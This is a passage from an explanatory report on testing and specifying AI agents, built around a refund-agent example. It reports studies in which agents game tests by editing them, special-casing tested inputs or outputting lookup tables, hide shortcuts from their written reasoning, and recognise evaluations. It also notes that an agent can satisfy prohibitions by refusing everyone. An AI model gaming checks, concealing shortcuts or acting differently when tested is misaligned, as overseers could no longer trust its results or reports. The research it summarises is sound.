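As with the refund agent's properties, an agent can obey every prohibition by refusing everyone. Bhardwaj's contracts don't prevent this, because they have no separate clause for what the agent must deliver, and they define the postcondition as any final state in which the invariants hold.

The contract also needs to state a result, and something other than the agent must judge whether the agent has achieved it. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, object that in most agent frameworks a step ends when the agent reports that it has finished. Their system has a worker, a gate and a budget. The gate is a program that inspects the work and that the worker can't modify. Only the gate's verdict can mark a step as done. The budget limits the number of attempts, including attempts to repair finished work after a later failure. In Meyer's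 terms, the gate is a postcondition check that the supplier doesn't control.

This moves the problem to the gate, which may be wrong in two ways that are hard to spot. First, it can pass because there is nothing to check. For example, a check for false citations in a report may pass if the worker deletes the report. Second, it can rely on a value the worker supplied, for instance by comparing the refund with the payment the worker entered in its summary instead of the one in the database.

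Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates in their own catalogue that could pass when there was nothing to check. All 47 had been through code review. They repaired these gates and tested them on correct work that they had deliberately damaged. The gates rejected all 209 damaged versions, but the researchers had used the same versions to guide the repairs. When they damaged the work in new ways without changing the gates, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged work. They ran no comparison with other agent frameworks.

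Retries make a weak gate weaker, since each bad attempt is another chance of a wrong acceptance. Requiring a language model to approve the work as well can't increase wrong acceptances, though it will reject more good work. Separating the gate from the worker stops the worker from tampering with it, but if the same model wrote both the work and the gate, both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task.

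### Writing the clauses

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, published in November, is about how a company arrives at a contract in the first place. Song keeps Meyer's three parts but changes what goes into them. Preconditions become the evidence the agent needs and the authority of whoever is asking. The postcondition becomes a set of acceptable outcomes, because an agent may reasonably solve a case, refuse it or pass it on. Invariants become prohibitions that software outside the model enforces. Each rule gets a permanent number, so that tests and production records can refer to it. For the refund agent, some of the rules might read:

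```
R01  acceptable:  refund the amount due, or refuse and name the rule
R02  must not:    treat a failed lookup as "no earlier refund"
R03  abstain:     when the order record is missing or out of date
R04  clarify:     when the customer has several matching orders
R05  escalate:    when the customer disputes the policy
```

R02 reflects what Song calls a common and costly mistake. If the database times out while the agent is checking for earlier refunds, the agent may mistake the empty reply for proof that there were none and pay a second time. The contract has to specify which sources the agent must consult and what it should do when one of them doesn't respond.

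The owner of the business process approves the rules, and engineers turn each one into concrete scenarios. An automatic check confirms that every rule has at least one scenario and one grader. Song's template requires the agent to pass every repeated trial for safety and abstention rules, and 95% of trials for quality rules. The contract should also state how many trials it requires, because an agent with a substantial failure rate can still pass a few in a row.

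Song's proposal has the least evidence of the four. Song offers a set of executable tests for allocating capacity and an invented example about approving product reviews, and notes that neither is a controlled experiment. The method seems sensible, but nobody has yet shown that teams using it build more reliable agents.

### Helpfulness, blame and replacement

Code can't evaluate a clause such as "be helpful". Bhardwaj's contracts can require a tone score of at least 0.7, but another model has to produce the score, so a reply may satisfy the clause only because that model misjudged it. Xiao and colleagues kept only the 37 τ²-bench rules that software can check from the names, order and contents of tool calls. This restriction also limited their contracts' protection against attacks hidden in emails and other data that an agent reads. The contracts cut the attackers' success rate from 18%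 to 5.3%, but 82% of the attacks that still succeeded involved no harmful tool call. The shop can write checkable rules for parts of helpfulness, such as requiring every refusal to name a rule, but an agent could follow them all and still fail to help a customer.

Blame becomes harder to assign when the supplier is a model. If the agent refunds the wrong order, the cause could be the model, the shop's instructions, a misleading tool result or a customer who lied. ContrAgent's assumptions separate out some of these causes, such as a broken authorisation service, but no monitor can check whether a customer is telling the truth. A developer could also write assumptions so broad that the agent is never at fault. When a contract is required to hold with probability 0.99, one overpayment doesn't breach it. Showing a breach takes a record of many sessions, so the contract is little help in deciding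 who should pay for a particular overpayment.

Only some guarantees still hold after the model is replaced. When Xiao and colleagues switched to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while the blocking rate of the agent that had the procedure only in its instructions dropped from 94% to 45%. Checks in code carry over because they don't depend on the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat any reliability certificate as void after a model upgrade because measured probabilities don't carry over.

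Meyer's rule is also hard to apply when one model replaces another, because nobody has written down everything the old model required and delivered. The new model may do as well on every clause and still need instructions phrased differently, which amounts to requiring more of its client. The shop can find this out only by running the new model with the old instructions and counting the failures, because comparing the two contracts won't reveal it.

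## Can an agent be developed test-first?

A team can write an agent's tests before its instructions, and can even have one AI agent write the tests while another revises the instructions until the tests pass. Writing the tests first exposes gaps in the specification early. It is less useful for proving that the finished agent works, because the agent may pass once by luck, and because an agent adjusted to pass the tests may still not meet the specification.

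### Beck's cycle

Test-driven development, which the programmer Kent Beck introduced, repeats three short steps. The programmer first writes a small test for something the program can't do yet and watches it fail. They then write the least code that makes the test pass. Finally, they tidy the code, for example by removing duplication, and rerun the tests to check that its behaviour hasn't changed. Programmers call these steps red, green and refactor because testing tools show failures in red and passes in green.

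The least code that passes a test can be trivial. If the first test of the refund function expects $40 for a customer who paid $40 and requested $55, a function that always returns 40 will pass. That function fails a second test, in which a customer who paid $90 wants $20 back, so the programmer has to move towards the real rule. This works because the programmer knows what the function is for and doesn't want to stop at the shortcut.

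Studies of test-first development on ordinary software disagree. In the summary by Kohl and colleagues, some found better code, wider test coverage and higher productivity, while others found an effect on quality but no gain in productivity, or even a loss. Differences in study design partly explain the disagreement. Some participants had little experience of the method, and the studies tended to look at new software instead of maintenance and to ignore long-term effects. So even for ordinary code, a team can't assume that writing tests first will save time.

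### Evaluation-driven development

For agents, Anthropic likewise recommends writing an evaluation for a planned ability before the agent has it, then improving the agent until it does well. It suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Good sources are bug reports, customer complaints and the checks that developers already make by hand before a release.

A few tasks are enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 80% takes about 22 trials of each version by the formula for unpaired regression tests, compared with 214 for a fall from 90% to 80%. The team will need more tasks as the agent improves and the effects of changes get smaller.

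Capability tasks can move to the regression suite once the agent passes them reliably. Because the agent scores near 100% on that suite, it can show when the agent gets worse but not when it gets better. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 until it realised that its tests were missing the model's gains on longer tasks. The tests had given the model only one attempt at short tasks.

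In Beck's cycle, a test usually stays red for minutes. A capability evaluation can stay red for months, because the team may be unable to fix the failure itself. Anthropic often builds features based on guesses about what models will be able to do a few months later. When a new model comes out, Anthropic runs the suite to see which guesses were right. A test can then turn green because the model improved, without any work by the product team.

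Anthropic bases its advice on its own and its customers' experience, not on a controlled comparison. The team behind its programming agent, Claude Code, first made quick changes in response to feedback from staff and users, and added evaluations later, beginning with narrow matters such as conciseness and file edits. An agent can evidently succeed without test-first development. Anthropic argues for writing evaluations early because a team that waits has to work out its criteria for success from a system already in use.

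### Compiling an agent from a specification

Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, automates the whole cycle. The method treats an agent's instructions as the output of a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The source is a structured specification. One for the refund agent might include these lines:

```
tools:      verify_identity, find_order, issue_refund
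policies:   1. never reveal personal data
            2. verify identity before any refund
            3. be helpful
decisions:  requested > paid -> refund the payment, explain the limit
guidance:   "late" means after the promised date, not the expected one
faults:     SKIP_AUTH_GATE, LEAK_PII_ON_DIRECT_REQUEST
```

The policies are in order of priority, and the decisions form a tree that covers every kind of case. The guidance explains ambiguous words. Without it, one test might expect a data-analysis agent to ask what "top customers" means while another expects an immediate answer, and no instructions could satisfy both. The last line lists mistakes the tests must be able to detect. The specification also requires the agent to end each turn by filling in a form with its decision and its place in the tree, so tests can check the form and the tool calls without interpreting free text.

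The method has four roles, all filled by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experiments.

| Role | Job | Access to tests |
|---|---|---|
| TestSmith | Writes the tests from the specification | Writes both visible and hidden ones |
| PromptSmith | Edits the instructions until the visible tests pass | Can read the visible ones but not change them |
| Built agent | Runs on the finished instructions | None |
| MutationSmith | Damages the finished instructions on purpose | None |

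TestSmith writes one basic test for each end point of the decision tree. It then follows CheckList's three kinds of test, paraphrasing the basic test and creating pairs of cases that differ in a single condition. TestSmith may include an expected result only if it can cite the clause that requires it. Simulated tools return fixed data that includes invented personal details, such as a social security number, and a test fails if these appear in the agent's reply. The basic tests are visible, while most of the variations and the boundary cases, such as an order exactly at the refund limit, are hidden. Hidden tests make up 30% to 60% of the total.

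PromptSmith runs the visible tests, groups the failures by cause, and makes the smallest edit that addresses the largest group. When fewer than ten tests fail, it works on those alone for up to eight attempts before returning to the full suite. It stops when every visible test passes or after six rounds. It can also rewrite tool descriptions. Rehan considers these often more effective than the main instructions for teaching an agent when to use a tool. In one example, the description "Verify user identity" became an instruction to call the tool before any change to an account.

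### What the compiled agents could do

Rehan wrote specifications for four agents, which handled customer support, database questions, computer outages and expense claims. Each had a first version and a revision with new requirements, such as another tool or a stricter policy. Work on the revision started from the first version's instructions. Each version had three runs, for a total of 24.

| Result | First version | Revision |
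|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed every visible test | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Average pass rate on hidden tests | 97% | 78% |
| Planted faults that the tests detected | 96% | 100% |
| Pass rate on tests of old behaviour | – | 97% |

The percentages cover only successful runs, so the 78% excludes the five revised agents that never passed their visible tests. One successful agent passed every visible test but only 51.1% of the hidden ones. Rehan counts it as usable because it passed a majority. A shop would hardly accept a refund agent with that score, because the hidden tests cover the same rules as the visible ones.

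The 97% pass rate for old behaviour is more encouraging, because PromptSmith had no access to those tests during the revision and so couldn't fit the instructions to them. But it is still below the pass rate required in continuous integration for ordinary code, and it again excludes the failed runs.

The failed runs with surviving logs missed only one or two visible tests. Rehan attributes two of the five failed revisions to contradictory tests and the other three to running out of rounds. Repairing one test often broke another, and repairing that one broke the first again. Rehan's explanation is that ambiguous wording in the specification had produced tests with conflicting expectations. Finding such ambiguity before release is the best argument for writing tests first, because a person can then decide what the specification should mean.

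The study is small and uses one model. Rehan didn't remove any part of the method to see whether it mattered, or compare it with other tools that improve instructions automatically. The specifications had only 10 to 14 decision points each, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an agent with 50. Some requirements, such as empathy, don't fit this kind of test. TestSmith also avoided writing very hostile messages because of its safety training, so a person has to write the tests for abusive customers. A typical run costs $2 to $3, so a larger study would be affordable.

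### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing checks whether a test suite can detect mistakes. A tool makes many small changes to ordinary code, such as replacing "<=" with "<", and runs the suite on each altered program. If an altered program passes every test, the suite has a gap.

Written instructions have no operators to swap, so MutationSmith receives a general intention, such as skipping the identity check, and rewrites the finished instructions to carry it out. A separate trial then confirms that the agent's behaviour has changed. Rehan discards a fault if it still has no effect after five attempts, which happened to 13% of them. The score is

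mutation score = faults that make at least one visible test fail / faults that take effect.

The tests missed two kinds of fault in the first versions. In one of three runs, they missed a database agent that made up numbers. In both successful runs of the outage agent, they missed the removal of the step that looks up the written procedure. A team could add a test for either fault, even if it ignored the overall score.

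The score is probably too high. The list of faults is part of the specification that TestSmith reads, so the score mainly reflects mistakes that somebody already thought of. Chance also produces false detections. If an agent passes each of 47 tests 99% of the time, it will fail at least one in 38% of runs even when nobody has damaged its instructions. Running the undamaged version through the suite several times would show how much of the score is due to chance. The planted faults are also easy to detect, since each has to show up in a short trial, while a real agent might skip an identity check only once in 200 conversations.

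### Red, green and tidying

A failing test is as useful for an agent as for ordinary code if it fails reliably. Suppose the shop discovers that its agent refunded a customer twice after the database failed to respond. Kohl and colleagues suggest turning such complaints into tests by replaying the customer's messages from the trace, with scripted model replies, until the conversation reaches the same point. If the agent refunds the customer twice in most trials, the team knows the fault is real and the test can detect it.

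If the agent pays twice in only 5% of trials, a single run of the new test will probably pass even before the team fixes the fault. The team would need 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. After the fix, it would need about as many clean trials to reasonably believe that the fix had helped.

When a new test of ordinary code passes before the code for it is written, the programmer suspects the test. If an agent passes a new test that early, the model may already behave as required, in which case the team doesn't need the instruction it was about to add. Rehan's starting instructions passed between 0% and 90% of the visible tests before any editing, depending on the quality of the instructions.

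Green is harder to define because an agent can pass by chance. PromptSmith's loop accepts the first run in which every visible test passes. If an agent passes each of 47 tests 98% of the time, a single run of the suite has a 39% chance (0.98^47) of passing. Over six rounds, the chance of at least one complete pass is 95%, even if the edits have no effect. The loop has the same weakness as rerunning a flaky test until it passes. Chance could also explain some of the back-and-forth in the failed runs, because a test that passed before an edit may fail afterward for reasons unrelated to the edit.

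Rehan recommends a stricter check before release but didn't carry it out. Ordinary tests must pass in at least nine of ten trials, and tests involving identity or personal data must pass in all 50. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass all 50 trials with probability 0.99^50, or 61%. By the rule of three, 50 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. An agent that succeeds only 80% of the time would meet the ordinary standard in 38% of attempts. The check as a whole becomes stricter as tests are added. With ten independent tests that each require 50 passes, an agent that fails each test 1% of the time would pass all ten less than once in a hundred attempts.

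There is no known way to refactor an agent's instructions that is sure to preserve its behaviour. Moving a paragraph or deleting a repeated sentence changes the model's input, and with it the probability of everything the model might do. In ordinary code, a programmer who renames a variable consistently knows that the program will still do the same thing, and the tests only guard against slips. The refactoring examples in Kohl and colleagues, such as splitting code into separate methods and renaming variables, all concern the code around the model.

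A team can test whether an edit to an agent's instructions was harmless, but detecting a 2-point fall takes thousands of trials, as it does with paraphrased requests. At $5 each, the trials would cost about $42,000, and the team would gain only tidier instructions. The tests can also miss the behaviour that changed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave programming agents four versions of their instructions, which made no statistically significant difference on ordinary problems. When the tests contradicted the written description, however, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed them anyway 92% of the time under one version and 1% under another. These versions differed in meaning, not only in wording, but a suite of ordinary problems would still have missed the difference in behaviour.

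Teams can still refactor their tools' code as usual. They can also move rules out of the agent's instructions and into that code, where refactoring is safe. They do better to treat an edit to the instructions as a new version of the agent.

### When something optimises against the tests

A test result is most informative when the tests did not influence what they measure. Test-first development removes that independence on purpose, because a person, PromptSmith or a training run keeps changing the agent until its score rises.

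Part of the damage is statistical, because picking the highest-scoring version favors lucky ones. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the refund agent's instructions, all with a true success rate of 80%, and runs each once on 50 tasks. The best of the 20 will score about 90% on average, but it would score about 80% on fresh tasks.

Running more trials reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't help when an edit fits the tests instead of the general rule. PromptSmith could add the sentence "A customer who paid $40 for a kettle never gets more than $40 back." The kettle test would then pass every time, but a customer who paid $30 for a toaster could still be overpaid. The function that always returned 40 had the same fault, but here the shop has to rely on an optimiser to replace the shortcut with the general rule.

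ImpossibleBench measures how often programming agents pass tests by disregarding their instructions. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests of existing problems to contradict the problem descriptions, told the agents to follow the descriptions and not to change the tests, and counted every pass as a violation. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of such problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter exercises. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction, and others wrote special code for the tested cases.

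This situation is artificial, but real test suites also contain errors, as the audits of SWE-bench Verified showed. Newer models do somewhat better but still have the problem. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's reward-hacking rate on impossible programming problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% when the instructions warned against such shortcuts. The corresponding rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

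*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used tests that were correct but incomplete. Agents had to build 30 programs, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and held-out tests checked combinations of features that the specification also required. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests. The gap between visible and held-out scores was larger for weaker models and tended to grow with program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

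In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it produced a table of the right outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the held-out ones. The search program around the agent selected by visible test score, so it kept the table and discarded the compiler, which was the better program.

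Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program, for example, passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out results "reward hacking", which is misleading for these cases because an honest programmer who ran out of time could leave the same gap. But for a team that relies on the visible tests, the result is equally bad whether or not the exploit was deliberate.

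Penalising the signs of a shortcut can make shortcuts harder to detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

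In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence, though the comparison covers only two runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. For the refund agent, a test that failed any trace in which the agent admitted skipping the identity check could have a similar effect. A check on the tool calls would not, because it would detect the missing call whether or not the agent mentioned it.

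### Do hidden tests solve the problem?

Hidden tests restore some of the lost independence. Rehan stored them where PromptSmith couldn't access them and ran them only after it had finished. The successful revisions passed every visible test but failed, on average, more than a fifth of the hidden ones.

That gap could also arise because the hidden tests are harder. TestSmith mostly put basic cases in the visible set and paraphrases, boundaries and other variations in the hidden one. SpecBench has the same limitation, because its held-out tests combine features that the visible ones check separately. Randomly dividing similar tests between the two sets would show more clearly how far an agent had been fitted to the visible ones. The harder tests would still be worth running, because customers also paraphrase and make requests that fall on a boundary.

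In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from programming agents while they worked cut the rate of passing impossible tests to almost zero, since an agent can hardly satisfy a wrong expectation it has never seen. But the agents also solved fewer of the original problems. One likely reason is that the tests contain details missing from the description, as some did in SWE-bench Verified. If so, a better description would help agents solve some of those problems without seeing the tests. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their scores on the original problems. This prevented them from editing the tests, but did not stop them from writing code that treated the tested cases specially.

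Making more tests visible does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added combined features to the visible tests, the gap for the database program fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler grew by 25 points, and the gap on several other tasks barely changed. Extra tests seem to help when the agent could already do the work but the original visible tests didn't require it.

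Hidden tests also become less reliable with use. Rehan suggests that teams in production move any hidden test that fails into the visible set and compile the agent again. This helps repair the agent, but the team then needs new hidden tests to check whether the repair generalises. Even if it never shows the hidden tests to PromptSmith, a team that compiles 20 agents and releases the one with the best hidden score is optimising against those tests, so the winning score will be too high.

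Some mistakes will get past both the visible and hidden tests. TestSmith writes all the tests from one specification, so if it misreads a clause, it can repeat the error in both sets. An agent that recognises when it is being tested could also pass both and behave differently with customers. Hidden tests may not be the best way to detect deliberate shortcuts either. Zhao and colleagues cite the EvilGenie benchmark, in which language models reading the agents' work detected more shortcuts than held-out tests did.

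A simpler measure is to give the agent an acceptable alternative when it can't pass the tests honestly. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for a person if they found an error in the task, GPT-5's rate of passing contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original problems dropped only slightly. Rehan similarly proposes that PromptSmith could report conflicting tests to a fresh copy of TestSmith, which would see the specification and a summary of the failures but not the hidden tests. If the conflict comes from an ambiguous policy, however, a person at the shop still has to decide what the policy is.

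## Which assurance habits break down when behaviour is learned?

Test results directly show only how an agent handled those tests, even if nobody tuned it to them. Programmers rely on a few habits to infer how a program behaves beyond its tests. They check that the tests executed all the code, test the parts before the whole, and let one input stand for others like it. They also expect a fix to change only what they intended, and a program to behave in use as it did under test. These habits make sense because a person wrote the program's rules and another person can read them. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted and nobody chose individually.

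### Executing every branch

A branch is a point where code can go either way, as in the refund function:

```
if requested > paid:
    refund = paid
else:
    refund = requested
```

A test in which the kettle customer asks for $55 takes the first route, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a test with a $20 request brings it to 100%. If the programmer had mistakenly written "refund = requested" in the first route, only a test that took that route could reveal the error. Incomplete coverage therefore always means that some code is untested. However, tests can reach 100% coverage without revealing that a rule was left out. A program that lacks the 30-day rule has no branch for it, so its tests can execute every line without trying a late refund.

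Researchers disagree about how well coverage predicts the number of faults a test suite finds. Bhardwaj calls the correlation well established, but *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites research that found none.

In a neural network, code coverage can't even find the gaps. The code multiplies and adds the same long lists of numbers whatever the input, so a handful of inputs can execute every line. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a unit in the network that combines several numbers into one output, and

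neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test / all neurons,

where t is a threshold the tester picks. The threshold matters a lot. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, coverage is 67% with t = 0 and 17% with t = 0.75.

A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digit images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *DeepXplore* concludes that neuron coverage measures thoroughness much better than code coverage. Neuron coverage distinguishes between test suites, but that doesn't mean it shows where the faults are.

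Harel-Canada and colleagues tested that link by generating images that deliberately raised neuron coverage. They built 2,095 test suites for eight networks that either classified images or steered a car. They counted a slightly altered image that fooled the network as a defect. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and defects found, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of the 64. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier studies looked more promising because their methods searched for inputs that would fool the network, and that search probably found the faults without help from coverage.

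The results for language models are similar. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared inputs that cause errors with inputs that merely contain random noise. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones, so coverage rose with new inputs of any kind. The coverage measures tracked how varied a test suite was in most of the configurations tested. Using them to guide the search for inputs that fool the model produced 4.56% more such inputs according to the paper's abstract, or 3.35% according to its introduction. The experiments used fairly small models, such as BERT and GPT-2. Measuring neurons in a larger model takes more computation, and a developer who rents a model from a provider usually can't see its neurons.

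### Counting what an agent does

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's regression-testing tool, measures coverage from an agent's traces, so it doesn't need access to the model's neurons. It has five measures.

| Measure | How it is calculated | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used / tools available | How the agent used each tool |
| Paths | Different sequences of actions and tools seen / estimated number possible | The amounts and order numbers in the calls |
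| States | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of different simplified states seen | Whatever the simplification leaves out |
| Boundaries | Extreme parameter values tried / all such values | Limits that depend on the case, such as what this customer paid |
| Models | Models tested / models the agent should support | A provider's changes to a model that keeps its name |

Nobody can list every path an agent might take, so AgentAssay estimates the total with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If the traces contain d different paths, of which f_1 appear once and f_2 appear twice, the estimate is

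d + f_1² / (2 f_2).

Suppose the refund agent's traces contain 12 paths, six of them seen once and three seen twice. The estimated total is 12 + 36/6 = 18, and coverage is 67%. If one more trial reveals a new path, the estimate rises to 13 + 49/6 = 21.2, and coverage falls to 61%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can fall in this way. The drop is sensible, because a new path suggests that more remain undiscovered, but a team with a coverage target would appear to lose progress by testing more.

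The refund agent could score highly on all five measures and still overpay. A trace that refunds $55 has the same path as one that refunds $40. The boundary measure would prompt a test of the largest amount the payment tool accepts, but the agent should refund no more than the customer paid for the order. A single trial also counts as covering a path, although the agent may handle the same path differently next time. The constant λ in the state measure is the number of states the team expects to find, and Bhardwaj admits that the team can learn this number only by testing.

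Bhardwaj says that a suite with higher coverage on all five measures can be expected to find more faults, and that the paper's experiments confirm this. But for those experiments the paper reports only the tokens, cost and time per trial. It doesn't compare coverage with the number of faults found, so there is no evidence for the claim yet.

Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted measure of adequate testing for agents. Developers rely on edge cases, samples of traces, clusters of similar requests, and each project's own failure thresholds. These methods leave large gaps. In the open-source projects the paper cites, only 7–8% of tests cover concerns such as security, speed or recovery from failed tools.

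Coverage measures are still useful for finding gaps in testing. If no test made the agent use its store-credit tool, the team knows it hasn't tested store credit. To find other gaps, the shop can list its rules and the kinds of request it receives, then count how many trials cover each one.

### Testing the parts and reasoning about the whole

A programmer who rewrites the inside of a function only has to check that the function still meets its contract. If it does, the rest of the program is unaffected, because it interacts with the function only through its inputs and outputs. This is why programmers can test parts separately and then reason about the whole.

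*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, warns that machine learning weakens this separation: "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a fraud detector learns from a customer's country and delivery address, which usually indicate the same verdict. If an engineer starts recording addresses differently and retrains the detector, it may rely more on the country and change its verdict for customers whose details have not changed. The paper also warns that improving one model can make a system worse, because other models may have learned to correct its old mistakes.

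An agent's parts can affect each other even without retraining. The model receives its instructions, tool descriptions, conversation and tool results as one text, and every word can influence what it writes next. If the shop adds a tool for store credit, the new description may change how often the agent offers an ordinary refund, even if the refund tool stays the same. The same model can also perform differently in different agent programs, as Devstral-2 did on SWE-bench Verified.

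Testing a part separately can therefore show that the agent will fail, but not that it will succeed. A payment tool that records the wrong amount will cause trouble in any agent, and a unit test finds that fault with far less effort than a long trial. But the team has to run the whole agent to learn whether it works. Huo and colleagues call for end-to-end tests for this reason, and say they are hard to build because they need an environment close to the real one, realistic requests, and checks on every side effect, such as files written or services called. When such a test fails, the team still has to find which part caused the failure.

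AgentAssay tests single agents and simple pipelines. It has no theory for deriving guarantees about a larger system from tests of its agents, which Bhardwaj leaves to future work.

### Letting one input stand for its neighbours

MIT's course teaches students to group the inputs that a program should treat alike and test one from each group. In the refund function, every request above the payment goes through the same comparison and assignment. If a request for $55 on a $40 order works, so will one for $56, and a programmer can confirm this by reading two lines. Inputs in the same group sometimes behave differently even in ordinary code, as they did in the Pentium's division fault, but a programmer can usually tell from the code where the groups begin and end.

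Image classifiers provided early evidence that learned systems don't treat inputs in such groups alike. Harel-Canada and colleagues used two standard attacks, which search for a small change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. One attack capped the change to any pixel at a set limit of between 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person would normally still see the same digit or animal.

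Dividing inputs into smaller groups doesn't solve the problem. Coverage measures for neural networks already divide the possible inputs finely, according to the network's internal activity. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* found inputs that fool the network throughout this space, while natural images were sparse. A tester who picks one natural image from each group will therefore miss many failures.

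These attacks use a program to search for the worst case, which is much more likely to find a weakness than a random customer is. But agents can also fail on innocent variations, as the tests with paraphrased requests showed.

For an agent, a team can replace the single representative with a random sample. The group "requests made more than 30 days after purchase" includes requests about every product, in every language and tone of voice, and nobody can read the model to check that these differences don't matter. If the agent correctly refuses all 59 requests drawn at random from the group, its failure rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. A single hand-picked request would give almost no evidence about that rate. The 5% limit applies only to the kinds of request the generator produces. It doesn't cover customers who try to trick the agent, so the shop also needs testers who try to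 trick it.

### Repairing one thing without breaking another

When a programmer corrects a function, software can list every other function that calls it. Code that doesn't use the function, directly or through shared data, will behave as before. The programmer may still make a mistake, but knows which code it could affect.

There is no such list for an edit to an agent's instructions. Anthropic reports that it needed many rounds of changes to both the instructions and the evaluation before Claude searched the web when it should and not when it shouldn't. In Xiao and colleagues' customer-service tests, adding the written procedure to the instructions made the agent block more forbidden requests but complete fewer permitted ones.

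Further training can have even less predictable effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the examples didn't mention. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. This didn't happen when users in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model apparently generalised something about the purpose of writing it. The training data was deliberately bad and the researchers chose the questions, so 20% isn't an estimate of the harm from an ordinary repair. But tests of the model's code would not have revealed the change in its other answers.

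Providers make far larger changes whenever they release a new model. In Xu and Wu's comparison of OpenAI's models, performance on some questions got worse even though average scores rose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports mixed results. The model improved on Opus 5 in coding, mathematics and long professional tasks. In long conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5, but requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 is much less prone than Sonnet 4.6 to flatter users or make things up, but slightly more prone to give excessively discouraging replies. The two changes in tone may be unrelated, but a team that tested only for flattery would have seen only an improvement.

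Even a model's name doesn't always identify which model answers a request. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, describes filters on Claude Fable 5 that pass certain requests, for example about biology or hacking, to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic had first announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests without telling the user, to avoid helping with the development of frontier models, but it dropped this within 48 hours after an outcry. A refund agent would rarely trigger such filters, but a team testing a security agent has to check which model answered each request.

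A team can reduce its exposure to model changes by asking the provider for a fixed version, where one is available. Providers retire old versions, so this mostly lets the team choose when to retest. After a change to either the model or its instructions, the retest has to include tasks that seem unrelated to the change. Repairs to ordinary code, such as the payment tool, don't have this problem.

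### Does an agent behave the same when it isn't being tested?

Ordinary programs behave the same under test as in use unless someone writes code to make them behave differently. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Investigators who find such code can read what it does. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, in which case investigators would have no such code to read.

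Many models can recognise test prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models with a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. In all six, the probe achieved an AUROC above 0.7, which means it would score a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real-use prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but the models may not use it.

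Recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it appear to be separate abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites research by Nayan and colleagues in which the three abilities varied independently. A model that acts on the recognition could behave better than usual because it expects to be judged. It could also behave worse, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, because it treats a simulation as having no real consequences. Its test score could therefore be too high or too low.

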